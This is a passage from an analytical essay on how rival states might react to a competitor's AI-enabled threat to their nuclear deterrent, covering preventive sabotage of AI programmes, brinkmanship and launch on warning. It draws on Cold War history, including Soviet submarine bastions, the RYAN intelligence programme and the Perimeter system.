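Sabotage is a less dangerous gamble. Suppose it has an even chance of stopping the shift, which keeps the rival at 50, and a chance q of starting the nuclear war. Otherwise it fails quietly and the rival gets 10. Sabotage is then worth 30 − 160q, which beats the 10 from waiting if q is below 12.5 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they show how a rival that would never deliberately start a nuclear war might still accept a sizeable risk of one.

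The leading state's inability to make a believable promise of restraint is central to the prediction. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, think preventive war is particularly plausible if a state will not or cannot commit in advance not to use artificial general intelligence (AGI) to dominate others. By AGI they mean AI that matches the most competent people at every kind of mental work. Rendall and colleagues mention that AGI might itself make binding commitments possible, but it is hard to see how it would bind a government that controlled it.

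They also give reasons to doubt that a rival would attack at all. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks might not work, and it is hard to imagine a state going to war with a nuclear power over something that looks harmless. But they think a government might accept the risk if it could see the other side's AI improving itself very quickly. They point out that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba.

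### Raising the risk of a war nobody wants

The economist Thomas Schelling argued that a state's threat to start a nuclear war is hard to believe if the war would destroy that state, but that it can credibly take steps that might lead to war by accident, such as putting forces on alert in a crisis. Each step adds some chance that events get out of control, and the side less willing to bear that chance backs down.

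A state that gains S by standing firm and loses C in a nuclear war should stand firm if the chance of war is below S/(S + C). If the AI leader has 10 points at stake and would lose 90 in a war, its limit is 10 per cent. A rival that has 30 points at stake and would also lose 90 can tolerate 25 per cent. The rival can therefore raise the risk to 15 per cent and expect the leader to give way.

If AI reduces the leader's potential loss from 90 to 40, the leader's limit rises to 20 per cent and the rival can still outlast it. If the loss falls to 10, the leader's limit is 50 per cent, and the rival has to back down first unless it cares much more about the outcome. The rival might care that much if it thought the leader meant to overthrow its government.

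Theorists who think this way expect a weaker state to make its forces more dangerous to threaten. Launch on warning and predelegation both do this by raising the chance of a launch that nobody in the capital wanted. Goldstein and Salib describe more extreme measures. A state could build a "dead hand" that fires its arsenal automatically unless someone sends a coded message at regular intervals. It could also threaten to detonate a hidden stockpile on its own territory, large enough to cause a nuclear winter. Missile defence would be irrelevant to this threat because no missile would have to get through.

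However, the stockpile would have to stay hidden, and ordinary brinkmanship works only if some of the rival's weapons can survive and reach the leader. As the leader's potential loss approaches zero, the risk it will tolerate approaches 100 per cent. The rival would have to adopt these measures while it could still do serious damage, which is another reason to expect it to react early.

A threatened state's domestic politics may limit how it responds. Green and Long point out that every nuclear state has to choose between making sure its weapons will fire when ordered and making sure they won't fire otherwise. Authoritarian governments, which worry about coups and unrest, may care more about the second. The Soviet leadership hated predelegation, or giving officers launch authority in advance, and its procedures required at least three members of the high command to authorise a launch. A ruler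 who distrusts his generals might prefer automated launch to predelegation, because it gives no extra officers the power to fire. Rendall and colleagues also think automation might attract weaker states that are losing ground.

### Whether partial protection is worth having

In the example above, the leader gained nothing by cutting its potential loss from 90 to 40, because the rival had three times as much at stake. Glaser and Fetter make a similar argument about Taiwan, which they regard as a secondary interest for the United States and a core interest for China. They conclude that the United States should give up damage limitation against China.

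Glaser and Fetter base part of their case on how few weapons it takes to ruin a country. In the 1960s, the American defence secretary Robert McNamara defined "assured destruction" as killing 20 to 25 per cent of the Soviet population and destroying half of Soviet industry. American planners thought this would take 200 one-megaton warheads. Later studies that included the effects of fire found that 40 could kill a fifth of the American population. Glaser and Fetter also think American and allied conventional forces are enough to protect Japan, so a partial defence against nuclear retaliation adds little to deterrence there.

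These theories predict that a US attempt to gain the ability to limit damage from Chinese nuclear retaliation would be dangerous even if it failed. China might use a few nuclear weapons early in a conventional war, for fear of losing the ability to use them later. If China began to disperse its launchers in a crisis, the United States would have a reason to strike before they became harder to find, and China, knowing this, would have a reason to disperse them sooner. China's mistaken belief that the United States could limit the damage would be enough to create these dangers.

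The political scientist Matthew Kroenig replied that damage limitation is a matter of degree. Any president would want to save as many Americans as possible, and he thinks the side with nuclear superiority is less likely to back down even when both can retaliate. He would accept that China will always have some ability to retaliate, but would keep a larger American arsenal and some ability to limit damage. Green and Long argued that this ability can be useful without being reliable, as long as China believes the United States would be readier to gamble in a desperate moment.

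Green and Long also saw a contradiction. If the threat of limited American retaliation already deters China from using a few nuclear weapons, why would American counterforce frighten it into using them early? Glaser and Fetter replied that China would probably be deterred, but not in every case. In a war over something it valued enough, vulnerability would lead it to decide sooner to use nuclear weapons. This answer seems sufficient, because a threat can prevent most crises and still make the remaining ones worse.

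The two sides also disagreed about who would win a long technical contest. Green and Long argued that Glaser and Fetter had considered China's countermeasures but not how the United States would respond to them. Glaser and Fetter replied that China could keep adapting too. It could build hundreds of cheap jammers for every missile, or make real launchers look like decoys. It could also move launchers into the Gobi Desert. Half an hour after its last sighting, a launcher driving at 65 kilometres an hour could be anywhere in a 3,300-square-kilometre area. They estimated that even the entire American ballistic missile force could destroy only 8 to 20 such launchers by covering the desert with warheads.

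If all that failed, China could launch its missiles on warning of an attack, which Glaser and Fetter thought the United States could not easily counter. Their view now looks too confident, because Pimpale estimates that missiles from nearby submarines could land before leaders ordered a launch. Glaser and Fetter also assumed an opponent rich and technically advanced enough to keep competing, which describes China much better than Russia or North Korea.

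Glaser and Fetter say they disagree with Green and Long less about the logic than about the size of the effects. The question is also unsettled in American policy. An article in War on the Rocks argued that the United States should stop targeting nuclear forces, because Russian and Chinese weapons will remain survivable enough to make such targeting pointless. It also quoted Franklin Miller, a former senior official, who wants to threaten both countries' key assets, including their military forces. Rivals aware of both positions have little choice but to prepare for Miller's.

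### Threats a rival cannot see

All these predictions depend on the rival knowing that it is in danger. It can respond to satellites and interceptors as they go into orbit, but it may get no warning if its opponent adopts better software for analyzing existing intelligence.

The state that leads in AI has to decide whether to tell its rival what it can do. A secret capability brings no political advantage, because the rival doesn't know to be more careful, but revealing it gives the rival a chance to counter it. Green and Long's later study, *Conceal or Reveal?*, argues that states are more likely to reveal a capability if they could replace it and if they doubt that the opponent could find a countermeasure.

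Software that finds mobile launchers may well lose its value once the rival learns how it works. If it relies on a pattern in how support vehicles visit a base, the rival could defeat it by changing the schedule. Thousands of orbiting interceptors, by contrast, would be impossible to hide and difficult to counter quickly. So the leader has most reason to keep quiet about the advantages that the rival could most easily remove. The rival may also fail to see a growing threat to its submarines, because the gains in sonar processing that Sanchez expects would be invisible from outside.

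A rival that did not know about a breakthrough would not balance against it, and in a crisis it might take risks it would otherwise have avoided. This is Fearon's first cause of war, in which one side misjudges the other's strength. If the rival learned of the breakthrough during the crisis, it would have time only for fast responses, most of which are dangerous.

The leader could also reveal only part of what it knows. The naval strategist James Holmes, reviewing Green and Long's study in *Article Review 145* (2020), suggests showing what a weapon can do while hiding the technical details. An AI leader might let a rival know it had followed a particular launcher for a month without explaining how. The rival would know its launchers could be tracked but not which countermeasure to use, so it might change its routines, buy different weapons and put more forces on alert all at once.

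A well-informed rival would also suspect breakthroughs that had not happened, because it can see the leader's general progress in AI and knows that the leader would hide the most useful military applications. It might respond by varying its forces and routines as a precaution, which would be cheap and mostly harmless. It might equally launch on warning against a threat that did not exist.

### Attacking the source of the lead

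A state that can't see or counter each new military use of a rival's AI might try to stop the AI itself. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) popularised this idea in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They argue that states will sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance, starting with covert interference in AI training and going as far as physical attacks on data centres. They expect the threat of sabotage to deter such bids, and call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

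They list several "superweapons" that AI might produce, including a way to find submarines, a way to locate every mobile launcher and a missile defence that leaves an enemy unable to strike back. They expect that merely pursuing these would tempt rivals to act before it is too late. As a precedent, they cite American plans in the early 1960s to cripple China's nuclear programme. But the United States did not carry out those plans, so the case is also an example of a government deciding against preventive action.

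*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a race to superintelligence would provoke an attack under almost the same assumptions that justify joining it. If superintelligence would let the United States disarm its rivals, China and Russia would see the American project as a threat to their existence. They might judge that they could launch a cyberattack or a conventional strike on data centres and chip factories without it escalating into nuclear war. The paper names three exceptions: the rival does not understand the stakes, the project stays secret, or the rival thinks it can win the race itself.

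The last exception may well apply to China, which is months behind and might prefer catching up to attacking, but not to Russia, which has no significant AI industry. On this argument, Russia has the stronger motive for sabotage, although China is probably more capable of it. China's motive also depends on what it expects to lose. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* lists the premises behind deterrence by sabotage. The first is that China would expect to lose its great-power status, or the Communist Party its hold on power, if the United States alone had superintelligence.

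Game theory gives some support to the prediction of sabotage. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* models a game in which the United States and China would grow fastest by cooperating, but if they play only once, each does best by sabotaging the other. As with any such model, the result depends on the payoffs the modeller chose. The paper then adds repeated play, new "wonder weapons" and pre-emptive strikes to the model.

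Michael Mazarr, also at RAND, thinks the threat behind MAIM is not believable. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. He adds that governments would have no clear threshold for attacking, and that a state that reached superintelligence first could block the attack anyway. He also thinks the comparison with mutual assured destruction is backwards. In his view, the Cold War stayed stable because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM depends on both sides being ready to do so.

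The criticism is strong against open attacks on a whole industry but weaker against covert sabotage, which could target one laboratory or military programme and might go unnoticed. Mazarr also expects superintelligence to arrive unevenly, in many small steps, so that no single moment gives one country total dominance. But uneven progress could still make a rival's second strike fail, because the leader would only need to be very good at a few tasks, such as tracking trucks and reading sonar.

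Fearon himself doubts that AI will overturn deterrence. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from superintelligence. If he is right, a rival that understood this would have little reason to attack preventively. Rendall and colleagues answer that even groundless fears of a first strike could make a state quick to fire in a crisis. Goldstein and Salib add that intact nuclear forces would protect only a state's most important interests. A state that led in AI could still win proxy wars and push its rivals out of other regions, so they would have reasons to resent its lead even if their nuclear forces were safe.

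### Restraint and resilience

Whether restraint could work depends on how much a state gains by racing alone. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a game to set out the usual argument for racing, which they criticise. Each state gets 3 points if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each state scores more by racing, whatever the other does, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma.

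Katzke and Futerman reject this view because a state that raced alone would still risk war, loss of control over its AI and a dangerous concentration of power at home. If those risks cut the payoff from racing alone from 4 to 2.5, a state does best to hold back when its rival does. They call this a trust dilemma. With these payoffs, though, a state should hold back only if it is more than 80 per cent sure that its rival will too.

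They think inspections could provide that confidence, because a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI. The largest training runs may be easy to distinguish, but software for finding missile launchers is much less likely to be, because it could run in an ordinary data centre. An agreement on superintelligence could therefore slow the general race but still leave a rival's second strike exposed to narrower systems.

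Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, and that the United States support this with better intelligence, continued investment and defences against all kinds of AI-related harm. He admits there is too little trust for promises to be enough. The main part of his proposal is resilience, which means dispersing and protecting data centres so that nobody could hope to win by striking first.

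His RAND colleagues Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also borrow from the Cold War. They want the United States to be able to ride out the arrival of AGI, whoever develops it first, by making its AI industry harder to disrupt and preparing to counter an opponent's AI-enabled weapons. They propose neither winning the race to AGI nor slowing it down.

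A leader that followed this advice would make sabotage less tempting, because an attack on a few data centres would achieve little, but it would not make the rival's missiles any safer. If the rival still feared for its second strike, it would have one fewer option and more reason to rely on launch on warning or predelegation. The same strategy would better suit the rival, which could apply it to its own nuclear forces, as Wohlstetter recommended in 1958. But the rival would have to finish the work before the leader learned to find those forces.

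## How rivals reacted when the United States came close to a disarming strike

The Soviet Union, and later Russia, had to protect its forces against a stronger United States in four periods: the American monopoly of 1945 to 1949, the years of Soviet inferiority up to 1962, the 1970s and 1980s, and the years after the Soviet collapse. Nobody outside government knows whether an American first strike would have succeeded in any of them. The beliefs and actions of leaders in Moscow matter more for a forecast, and historians can partly reconstruct them from Soviet documents, interviews and memoirs.

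### The American monopoly

In August 1945, the Soviet Union had no nuclear weapons, so the United States could bomb Soviet cities without risking nuclear retaliation. The Soviet Union was in roughly the position a rival would be in after a successful disarming strike. But the threat was smaller than it looked. In mid-1948, the United States had about 50 bombs, all unassembled, and 39 men needed more than two days to assemble one. Only about 30 bombers could carry them.

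Stalin had good intelligence on the American atomic programme and, according to PBS Wisconsin, knew more about it than Harry Truman did when Truman became president. He did not think the bomb had made great wars impossible. *MAD, not Marx* (Craig and Radchenko, 2018) recounts that he predicted at the end of the Second World War that the great powers would recover for 15 or 20 years and then fight again. *Stalin and the Bomb* (Holloway, 1994) argues that he expected Washington to use its nuclear monopoly to intimidate him, and thought that giving way would only invite more pressure.

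Stalin conceded little and built a bomb. The crash programme began in August 1945 and, with help from spies, produced a successful test four years later. The CIA had thought 1953 the most likely date. In the meantime, the Soviet army in central Europe could threaten to overrun America's friends there. Moscow also spent heavily on air defence, though probably only partly out of fear of the bomb. Two RAND analysts traced this spending to the German invasion, according to the American defence institute NIPP (2024).

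Stalin was willing to confront the United States while it was the only country with nuclear weapons. He blockaded West Berlin in June 1948, but his forces did not shoot down the aircraft that supplied the city, and he lifted the blockade after 11 months.

### Bluff, Berlin and Cuba

By the late 1950s the Soviet Union had nuclear weapons, but the United States knew where most of them were. *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (Long and Green, 2015) describes how American officers debriefed more than 300,000 people who had returned from the Soviet Union after the war, and how spy planes and then satellites filled gaps in what the officers had learned. Andrew Marshall of RAND noted in 1960 that the Soviet air force kept no bombers on ground alert and needed six to eight hours just to load them.

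Nikita Khrushchev, who led the Soviet Union from the mid-1950s, thought a small arsenal was enough. At the start of 1960 he had about a dozen intercontinental missiles. His General Staff believed it would take 300 to destroy the United States completely, but Khrushchev had returned from a visit to President Eisenhower convinced that Americans would find even one nuclear explosion in their cities unacceptable. He planned to cut at least a million soldiers and spend the savings on the economy.

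Khrushchev bluffed to make up for Soviet nuclear inferiority. He boasted that Soviet factories turned out missiles like sausages, and in 1958 he told Mao Zedong that he held America by the throat. When Britain and France abandoned their invasion of Egypt in 1956, he credited his own nuclear threats, although Craig and Radchenko say the threats had nothing to do with it. He seems to have concluded from this that bluffing worked.

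The bluff also persuaded many Americans that they faced a "missile gap", which helped justify a faster American build-up and left the Soviet Union further behind. Satellite photographs then exposed the bluff. In 1961, President Kennedy ordered a first-strike plan on the grounds that the Soviets had no operational missile force, and that October a senior Pentagon official, Roswell Gilpatric, told the public how far ahead the United States was.

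Khrushchev also took risks. In 1958 he demanded that Western troops leave Berlin within six months, and he put the chance of war over the city at about 5 per cent. By Schelling's reasoning, that risk made sense only if Berlin mattered to him at least a nineteenth as much as avoiding a nuclear war. Khrushchev apparently decided it didn't, because within weeks his envoy told Washington that the demand was not an ultimatum.

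In May 1962 Khrushchev decided to put nuclear missiles in Cuba. The plan called for about 40 launchers, when the Soviet Union had only a few dozen missiles that could reach the United States from its own territory. The older explanation is that he wanted a shortcut to nuclear parity, using shorter-range missiles he already had. Later historians, many of them Russian, put more weight on saving Fidel Castro's government from an American invasion, and Craig and Radchenko stress prestige, since the United States had missiles in Turkey. These motives are compatible, but Soviet troops with conventional weapons could have helped to defend Cuba, so nuclear inferiority probably explains at least why he chose nuclear missiles.

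The first missiles reached Cuba in under four months, whereas new intercontinental missiles would have taken years. But the deployment in Cuba set off the most dangerous crisis of the Cold War. The Americans involved never agreed on how dangerous it was. The treasury secretary, Douglas Dillon, saw no real risk of a nuclear exchange, the national security adviser put the risk at one in 100, and Kennedy reportedly put the odds of war between one in three and even (Hellman 2022). None of them knew at the time that the Soviet force in Cuba also had short-range nuclear weapons for use against an invasion.

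Khrushchev told his commander in Cuba not to use nuclear weapons without permission from Moscow, then offered to withdraw the missiles if Kennedy promised not to invade. He had his acceptance of Kennedy's terms read out on the radio because he feared that a delay could start a war. Craig and Radchenko think he would have looked for a way out even without nuclear inferiority, because he was determined not to start a nuclear war. Kennedy's behaviour fits their account better than the view that inferiority forced Khrushchev to back down, since Kennedy had a huge advantage and still gave up the missiles in Turkey, on condition that the deal stayed secret.

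In their 2020 book, reviewed in *Just Like Yesterday?* (2023), Lieber and Press argue that the small Soviet arsenal made an American attack less likely in peacetime, but that the United States would have had every reason to destroy it first if war had broken out.

The more lasting Soviet response came later in the 1960s. The Soviet Union built many more missiles, hardened their silos, and cut the time it needed to launch in a crisis from hours to minutes. Craig and Radchenko argue that it did not have a comprehensive second-strike capability until the end of that decade, about 20 years after the first Soviet bomb.

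### The hunt for submarines and mobile missiles

Submarines were meant to give the Soviet Union a lasting second strike. But its early missile submarines carried short-range missiles, so they had to sail into the Atlantic through the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, where the United States and its allies could listen for them.

The American network of seabed microphones, called SOSUS, relied on how sound travels in deep water. Sound slows as the water gets colder with depth, then speeds up as the pressure rises. It bends back towards the slow layer in between, so it stays there and can travel hundreds of miles. SOSUS gave only a Soviet submarine's rough position, which the navy passed to patrol aircraft and quiet attack submarines. An attack submarine could sometimes follow its target for an entire patrol. In 1970 alone, American submarines collided with the Soviet boats they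 were trailing at least three times.

Moscow learned from a spy ring in the US Navy that the United States was tracking its submarines. Its new Delta-class submarines, which entered service in the 1970s, could hit the United States from protected waters near their home ports, which analysts call bastions. Soviet engineers had started work on the longer-range missile in the mid-1960s, so the spying cannot fully explain the move to these waters. The Soviet navy also made its submarines quieter. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) says that the United States needed years to recover even part of its ability to track them.

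The Soviet bastions were too shallow for sound to travel far, so the US Navy used sensors it could lay quickly and ships that towed long sonar arrays. It also reportedly tapped Soviet communication cables on the seabed. Admiral David Jeremiah, who commanded the Pacific Fleet in the mid-1980s, recalled that it could identify individual Soviet submarines and do "something quite serious" to them at short notice. But nobody ever tested whether American crews could sink them all at once.

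The Soviet Union also put missiles on trucks and trains. It deployed its first road-mobile intercontinental missile, which NATO called the SS-25, in 1985. That July, President Reagan ordered an urgent programme to target such weapons that aimed to destroy at least 50 to 75 per cent of them. Destroying 75 per cent would have limited the damage from Soviet retaliation, but it would not have been a disarming strike because a quarter of the launchers would have survived.

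American intelligence tried to learn how the launchers operated by intercepting their radio traffic. Each launcher travelled with a command vehicle, a fuel tanker and guards, and the crews had to talk to each other. If a crew reported that it was at a numbered site, and analysts had already worked out where that site was, a single message could reveal the launcher's position. The air force also studied ways to redirect ten missiles in just under 12 minutes. But the missiles would then have taken another half an hour to arrive, by which time a launcher driving at 40 kilometres an hour could have been anywhere within an area of about 2,500 square kilometres. Even instant retargeting would only have halved that area.

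### How worried Soviet leaders were

In *The MAD Who Wasn't There* (2017), Green and Long argue that Soviet leaders did not believe their ability to retaliate was guaranteed. They think Moscow feared that the United States could gain a real advantage if the Soviet Union stopped competing, and that it spent heavily to prevent this. That would explain why it kept building weapons when it already had thousands of warheads.

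Long and Green's case for American success relies heavily on partial evidence. Ross (2015), in *Article Review 41*, predicted that critics would object to how often their 2015 article falls back on words such as "surely", "likely" and "could have". The American archives do not settle the matter, because censors blacked out two pages on mobile missiles in an official intelligence history. One of the Russian sources on the tracking of missile trains was citing the Western press, so he does not independently confirm it. Long and Green claim only that American intelligence was much better than most experts thought, and take no position on whether a first strike would have worked.

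Fear may not have been the only reason for Soviet spending. In the Texas National Security Review's *Book Review Roundtable* on Green's later book, Scott Sagan wanted the book to pay more attention to bureaucracies, which can keep buying weapons whatever the leadership believes. Milne (2017), in an archival dissertation, found no constant consensus in Washington or Moscow on whether mutual vulnerability was inescapable. It seems safest to conclude that some Soviet leaders and generals doubted their deterrent some of the time, and in a nuclear bureaucracy that may be enough to get an expensive programme approved.

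The Arms Control Association's *The Revolution That Failed*, a review of the same book, raises a different objection by pointing out that the nuclear balance had almost no effect on Vietnam, the 1973 Middle East war or the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. This is good evidence that a modest nuclear advantage brings little political leverage. But it is weaker evidence about whether rivals will arm in response, because a government can spend heavily to prevent an advantage that its opponent could never have used.

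The Soviet build-up of the 1970s also frightened the United States. Moscow could regard its new weapons as insurance, but to Washington they looked like preparation for a first strike. The United States launched its own build-up largely in response (Podvig 2008, *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*). Soviet documents later showed that American intelligence had overrated the accuracy of the new missiles, which could not have disarmed the United States.

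### Launch on warning and the search for signs of attack

Better American missiles gave the Soviet Union a reason to fire sooner. It built warning radars around 1970 and began launching satellites to detect missile exhaust a few years later. By the early 1980s it could plan to launch its silo-based missiles before American warheads arrived. It also prepared to strike first if war seemed certain and to retaliate after absorbing an attack.

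The Soviet warning system was new and unreliable. On 26 September 1983, its satellites detected what appeared to be five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged this a false alarm, partly because a real attack would probably involve far more than five. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered the alarm. Petrov reported to superiors, so an error by him alone would not have started a war. But the incident happened at a very tense time, less than a month after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner.

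Soviet leaders also wanted warning of an attack before it was launched. In 1981, Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, started an intelligence programme called RYAN, from the Russian initials for a nuclear missile attack. Intelligence officers abroad had to watch for signs of preparation, such as lights on late in government offices, unusual movements by senior officials, and blood donor campaigns. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for Britain, said many of his colleagues did not believe an attack was coming. They reported the signs anyway because Moscow had asked for them, and Moscow could then take the reports as confirmation.

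RYAN also used a KGB computer model that scored Soviet power as a percentage of American power, based on thousands of indicators, according to a 1990 report by the American president's intelligence advisory board that the government released in 2015. Analysts reportedly considered a score of 60 or more safe and one below 40 dangerous, and by 1984 the score had fallen to about 45. Using a single number made it easier to report that the Soviet Union was getting closer to danger, although nobody could know at what score the danger began.

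In November 1983, NATO rehearsed its procedures for releasing nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer. Soviet commanders put some nuclear-capable aircraft in East Germany and Poland on higher alert. The US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board thought the risk of war had been serious. The historian Simon Miles disagreed in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), arguing that Soviet leaders did not expect an imminent attack. The aircraft alert is well documented, but it is much less clear what Soviet leaders believed.

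### How Perimeter worked

Launch on warning could fail if an attack on Moscow killed the leaders before they gave the order. American missiles stationed in West Germany from late 1983 could reach the western Soviet Union in well under 15 minutes. Green and Long also cite East German intelligence reports of an American electronic warfare programme, CANOPY WING, that could interfere with Soviet control of nuclear forces. Soviet engineers had begun developing the Perimeter system in the 1970s to ensure that an order to retaliate would still get through, and it went on duty in 1985. The fullest public account is in *The Dead Hand* (2009) by the journalist David Hoffman, who relied on Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who had worked on the system.

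On that account it would have worked in five steps:

1. In a crisis, the leadership or General Staff switches the system on, which gives advance permission to launch.
2. Sensors across the country look for signs of nuclear explosions, such as flashes, ground shocks and radiation.
3. A small crew in a deep, spherical bunker checks whether it can still reach the leadership.
4. If it has permission, has lost contact, and the sensors show explosions on Soviet soil, the crew fires special command missiles.
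5. These missiles carry radio transmitters instead of warheads. As they fly over the country, they broadcast launch orders to the nuclear forces that have survived.

In a Soviet test in November 1984, a command missile broadcast a launch order, and an intercontinental missile launched in response. Until 1991, the United States also had missiles that could broadcast launch orders.

People controlled the first and fourth steps. Soviet designers had considered a fully automatic version, the true "dead hand", but Hoffman reports that the leadership rejected it. Perimeter therefore combined automation with predelegation, and the final decision fell to junior officers. They may not have been much of a safeguard, because they would have been cut off deep underground with a checklist indicating that their country was under nuclear attack.

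Yarynich thought Perimeter made war less likely. If leaders received an unclear warning, they could switch it on and wait, instead of firing at once for fear of losing the chance. But Perimeter could also make an attack on communications more dangerous. If CANOPY WING had cut the bunker off from Moscow during a crisis, the loss of contact would have met one of the three conditions for launch.

The Soviet Union kept the system secret, and Western readers learned of it only in 1993. The secrecy meant that the system could not deter the United States, but it could still reassure the Soviet leadership, which may have been its main purpose.

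In 2011 Sergei Karakaev, the commander of Russia's missile forces, confirmed that Perimeter existed and was on duty. Viktor Yesin, a former chief of staff of those forces, said in 2018 that Russia had improved the system, but he worried that too few missiles might survive for it to launch. In July 2025 the former president Dmitry Medvedev alluded to the "dead hand" during a public quarrel with Donald Trump. These statements don't establish whether the system stays on in peacetime, how much of it is now automatic, or whether a crew still has to act, so reports that it could start a war by itself go beyond what is known.

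### Russia's decline and the claim of nuclear primacy

The Soviet Union and the United States signed the START treaty in 1991, months before the Soviet collapse. *Negotiating Primacy* (2025) argues that the treaty tipped the nuclear balance in Washington's favour and was a win for its idea of a stable balance, rather than a shared acceptance of mutual vulnerability.

Russia then became much weaker. It could not afford to replace its ageing missiles, its warning satellites left gaps in coverage, and its missile submarines made no patrols in 2002. In 2006, Lieber and Press argued in *The End of MAD?* and in *Foreign Affairs* that the age of mutual assured destruction was ending. They said the United States might soon be able to destroy all of Russia's or China's long-range nuclear forces in a single strike.

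They modelled a surprise attack on Russian forces at their normal peacetime readiness. They assigned several American warheads to each silo, submarine base, airfield and mobile missile garrison, then used standard formulas to estimate each target's chance of survival from its hardness and the warheads' accuracy, power and reliability. The attack had a good chance of destroying every target, even if American weapons were 20 per cent less accurate than assumed, if only 70 per cent of them worked, or if Russian silos were 50 per cent harder. China looked even more exposed, with just 18 intercontinental missiles, all unfuelled and at fixed sites.

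Russia had roughly 250 missiles in silos in 2006, so an attacker would have needed about a 99.7 per cent chance of destroying each one to have even odds of destroying them all. Success also depended on surprise, because the strike would have failed if even a few submarines had been at sea or a few launchers out on the roads. Lieber and Press acknowledged that a real attack would involve many uncertainties.

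Their article caused an uproar in Russia. Yegor Gaidar, a former acting prime minister, wrote in the *Financial Times* that it would be hard to find a better way to push Russia and China into cooperating on nuclear technology. Peter Flory, a Pentagon official, denied in *Foreign Affairs* that the United States was seeking a first-strike capability. Other specialists, including Podvig, argued that the model did not show a usable advantage. Bruce Blair and Chen Yali argued in *The Fallacy of Nuclear Primacy* (2006) that no American president could be confident enough to attack. The Chinese physicist Li Bin called American primacy a paper tiger with whitened teeth, meaning that better weapons did not make the threat to use them more believable.

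Those last two arguments do not refute the model, and a Russian general could not plan on American caution. Russia had been adapting since long before 2006. In 1993 it dropped the Soviet pledge never to use nuclear weapons first, which cost nothing and made up for its weak army. It also kept the ability to launch on warning, which was risky because its warning system was decaying. In January 1995, Russian radar operators mistook a Norwegian research rocket for a possible attack, and President Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was activated. Specialists disagree about how close he came to ordering a launch, and many think he was not close.

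Russia took much longer to repair its forces. It tested a new mobile missile with several warheads in 2007 and built new warning radars. Hans Kristensen counted ten Russian submarine patrols in 2008, up from three the year before. Most of these programmes began before Lieber and Press's article appeared, and rising oil revenue probably did more for them than fear of the first strike it described. In 2018, President Putin unveiled a nuclear-powered cruise missile and the Poseidon torpedo, which he said were a response to American missile defence. *Red Glare* (Long 2018) traces such weapons partly to the memory of the Second World War. China also moved to mobile missiles in these years, but its large expansion came much later.

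### Responses by period, and how AI may differ

| Period | American advantage | Moscow's main responses | Time they took | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1945–1949 | Only state with nuclear weapons | Own bomb, large army in Europe, air defence | Four years for the bomb | War over Berlin |
| 1950s–1962 | Far more weapons, and good intelligence on Soviet bases | Bluff, missiles in Cuba, then silos and faster launch procedures | Bluff at once; Cuba under four months; a secure second strike by the late 1960s | War over Berlin or Cuba |
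| 1970s–1980s | Submarine tracking, accurate missiles, threats to command and control | Bastions, mobile missiles, launch on warning, RYAN, Perimeter | Mostly five to ten years or more; RYAN much less | False alarms and misread exercises |
| After 1991 | Russian decline and better American weapons | Arms treaties, readiness to use nuclear weapons first, launch on warning, later new missiles and radars | Two years for the change of doctrine; 15 or more to rebuild forces | False alarms from a decaying warning system |

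Moscow never attacked the source of the American lead in any of these periods. Instead, it spied on American laboratories and the US Navy, and copied or countered what it found. That is some evidence against predictions of preventive war. But Moscow had no easy, deniable way to stop the American programmes, and a cyberattack on an AI company might give a rival one.

These four periods are a small sample, and they are not independent because they mainly involve the same two countries. The Soviet leaders who ordered Perimeter had lived through the Cuban missile crisis and the German invasion. A Chinese leader who had experienced neither might accept more vulnerability, as China did for decades, or might react faster.

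The American advantages also grew slowly. The Soviet Union had most of the 1960s to develop longer-range submarine missiles, and Russia had been declining for 15 years when Lieber and Press published their model. Nearly all the safer responses in the table took longer than the two to five years that Pimpale thinks an AI leader would need. A rival with three years would have to choose among bluffing, faster launch procedures, spying and something like the Soviet missile deployment in Cuba.

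The United States never carried out a disarming strike. Americans knew in 1961 that Soviet forces were weak and drew up a plan to attack them, but did not use it. This is encouraging, but it means nobody learned whether the Soviet countermeasures would have worked. Some responses were also dangerous in themselves, and succeeded only because people made good decisions under pressure, as Khrushchev did over Cuba and Petrov did at his console. If AI gave people in their position less time to decide, or replaced them, the Cold War record would be a poor guide to how often such decisions turn out well.

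## How rivals reacted to American missile defence

Russian planners have feared that a missile shield would tempt Washington to launch a first strike and then shoot down the few Russian missiles that survived, according to the Associated Press's *Putin hails Russia's test launch of a new ballistic missile* (2026). A rival would have much the same fear if the country leading in AI learned to find the rival's launchers, so missile defence is the closest precedent for the threat from AI.

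Governments usually announce missile defences years before they can build them, so it is possible to see whether rivals react to the plan or wait for the hardware. *The Golden Dome Proposal is Destabilizing and Dangerous*, by the physicists Lamb and Grego (2026), argues that adversaries respond to what a defence might one day do as well as to what it can do now. A defence that doesn't work can therefore still start an arms race. The record since the 1960s mostly supports this argument, although rivals have often had other reasons for building the weapons they blamed on American defences.

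### Multiple warheads and the ABM Treaty

The Soviet Union was ahead in missile defence at first, and the United States reacted to it. In March 1961 a Soviet interceptor destroyed a missile warhead in a test, and a few years later American intelligence saw launch sites being built around Moscow. A second network, the Tallinn Line, was designed to shoot down aircraft, but some analysts initially thought it would protect much of the country against missiles.

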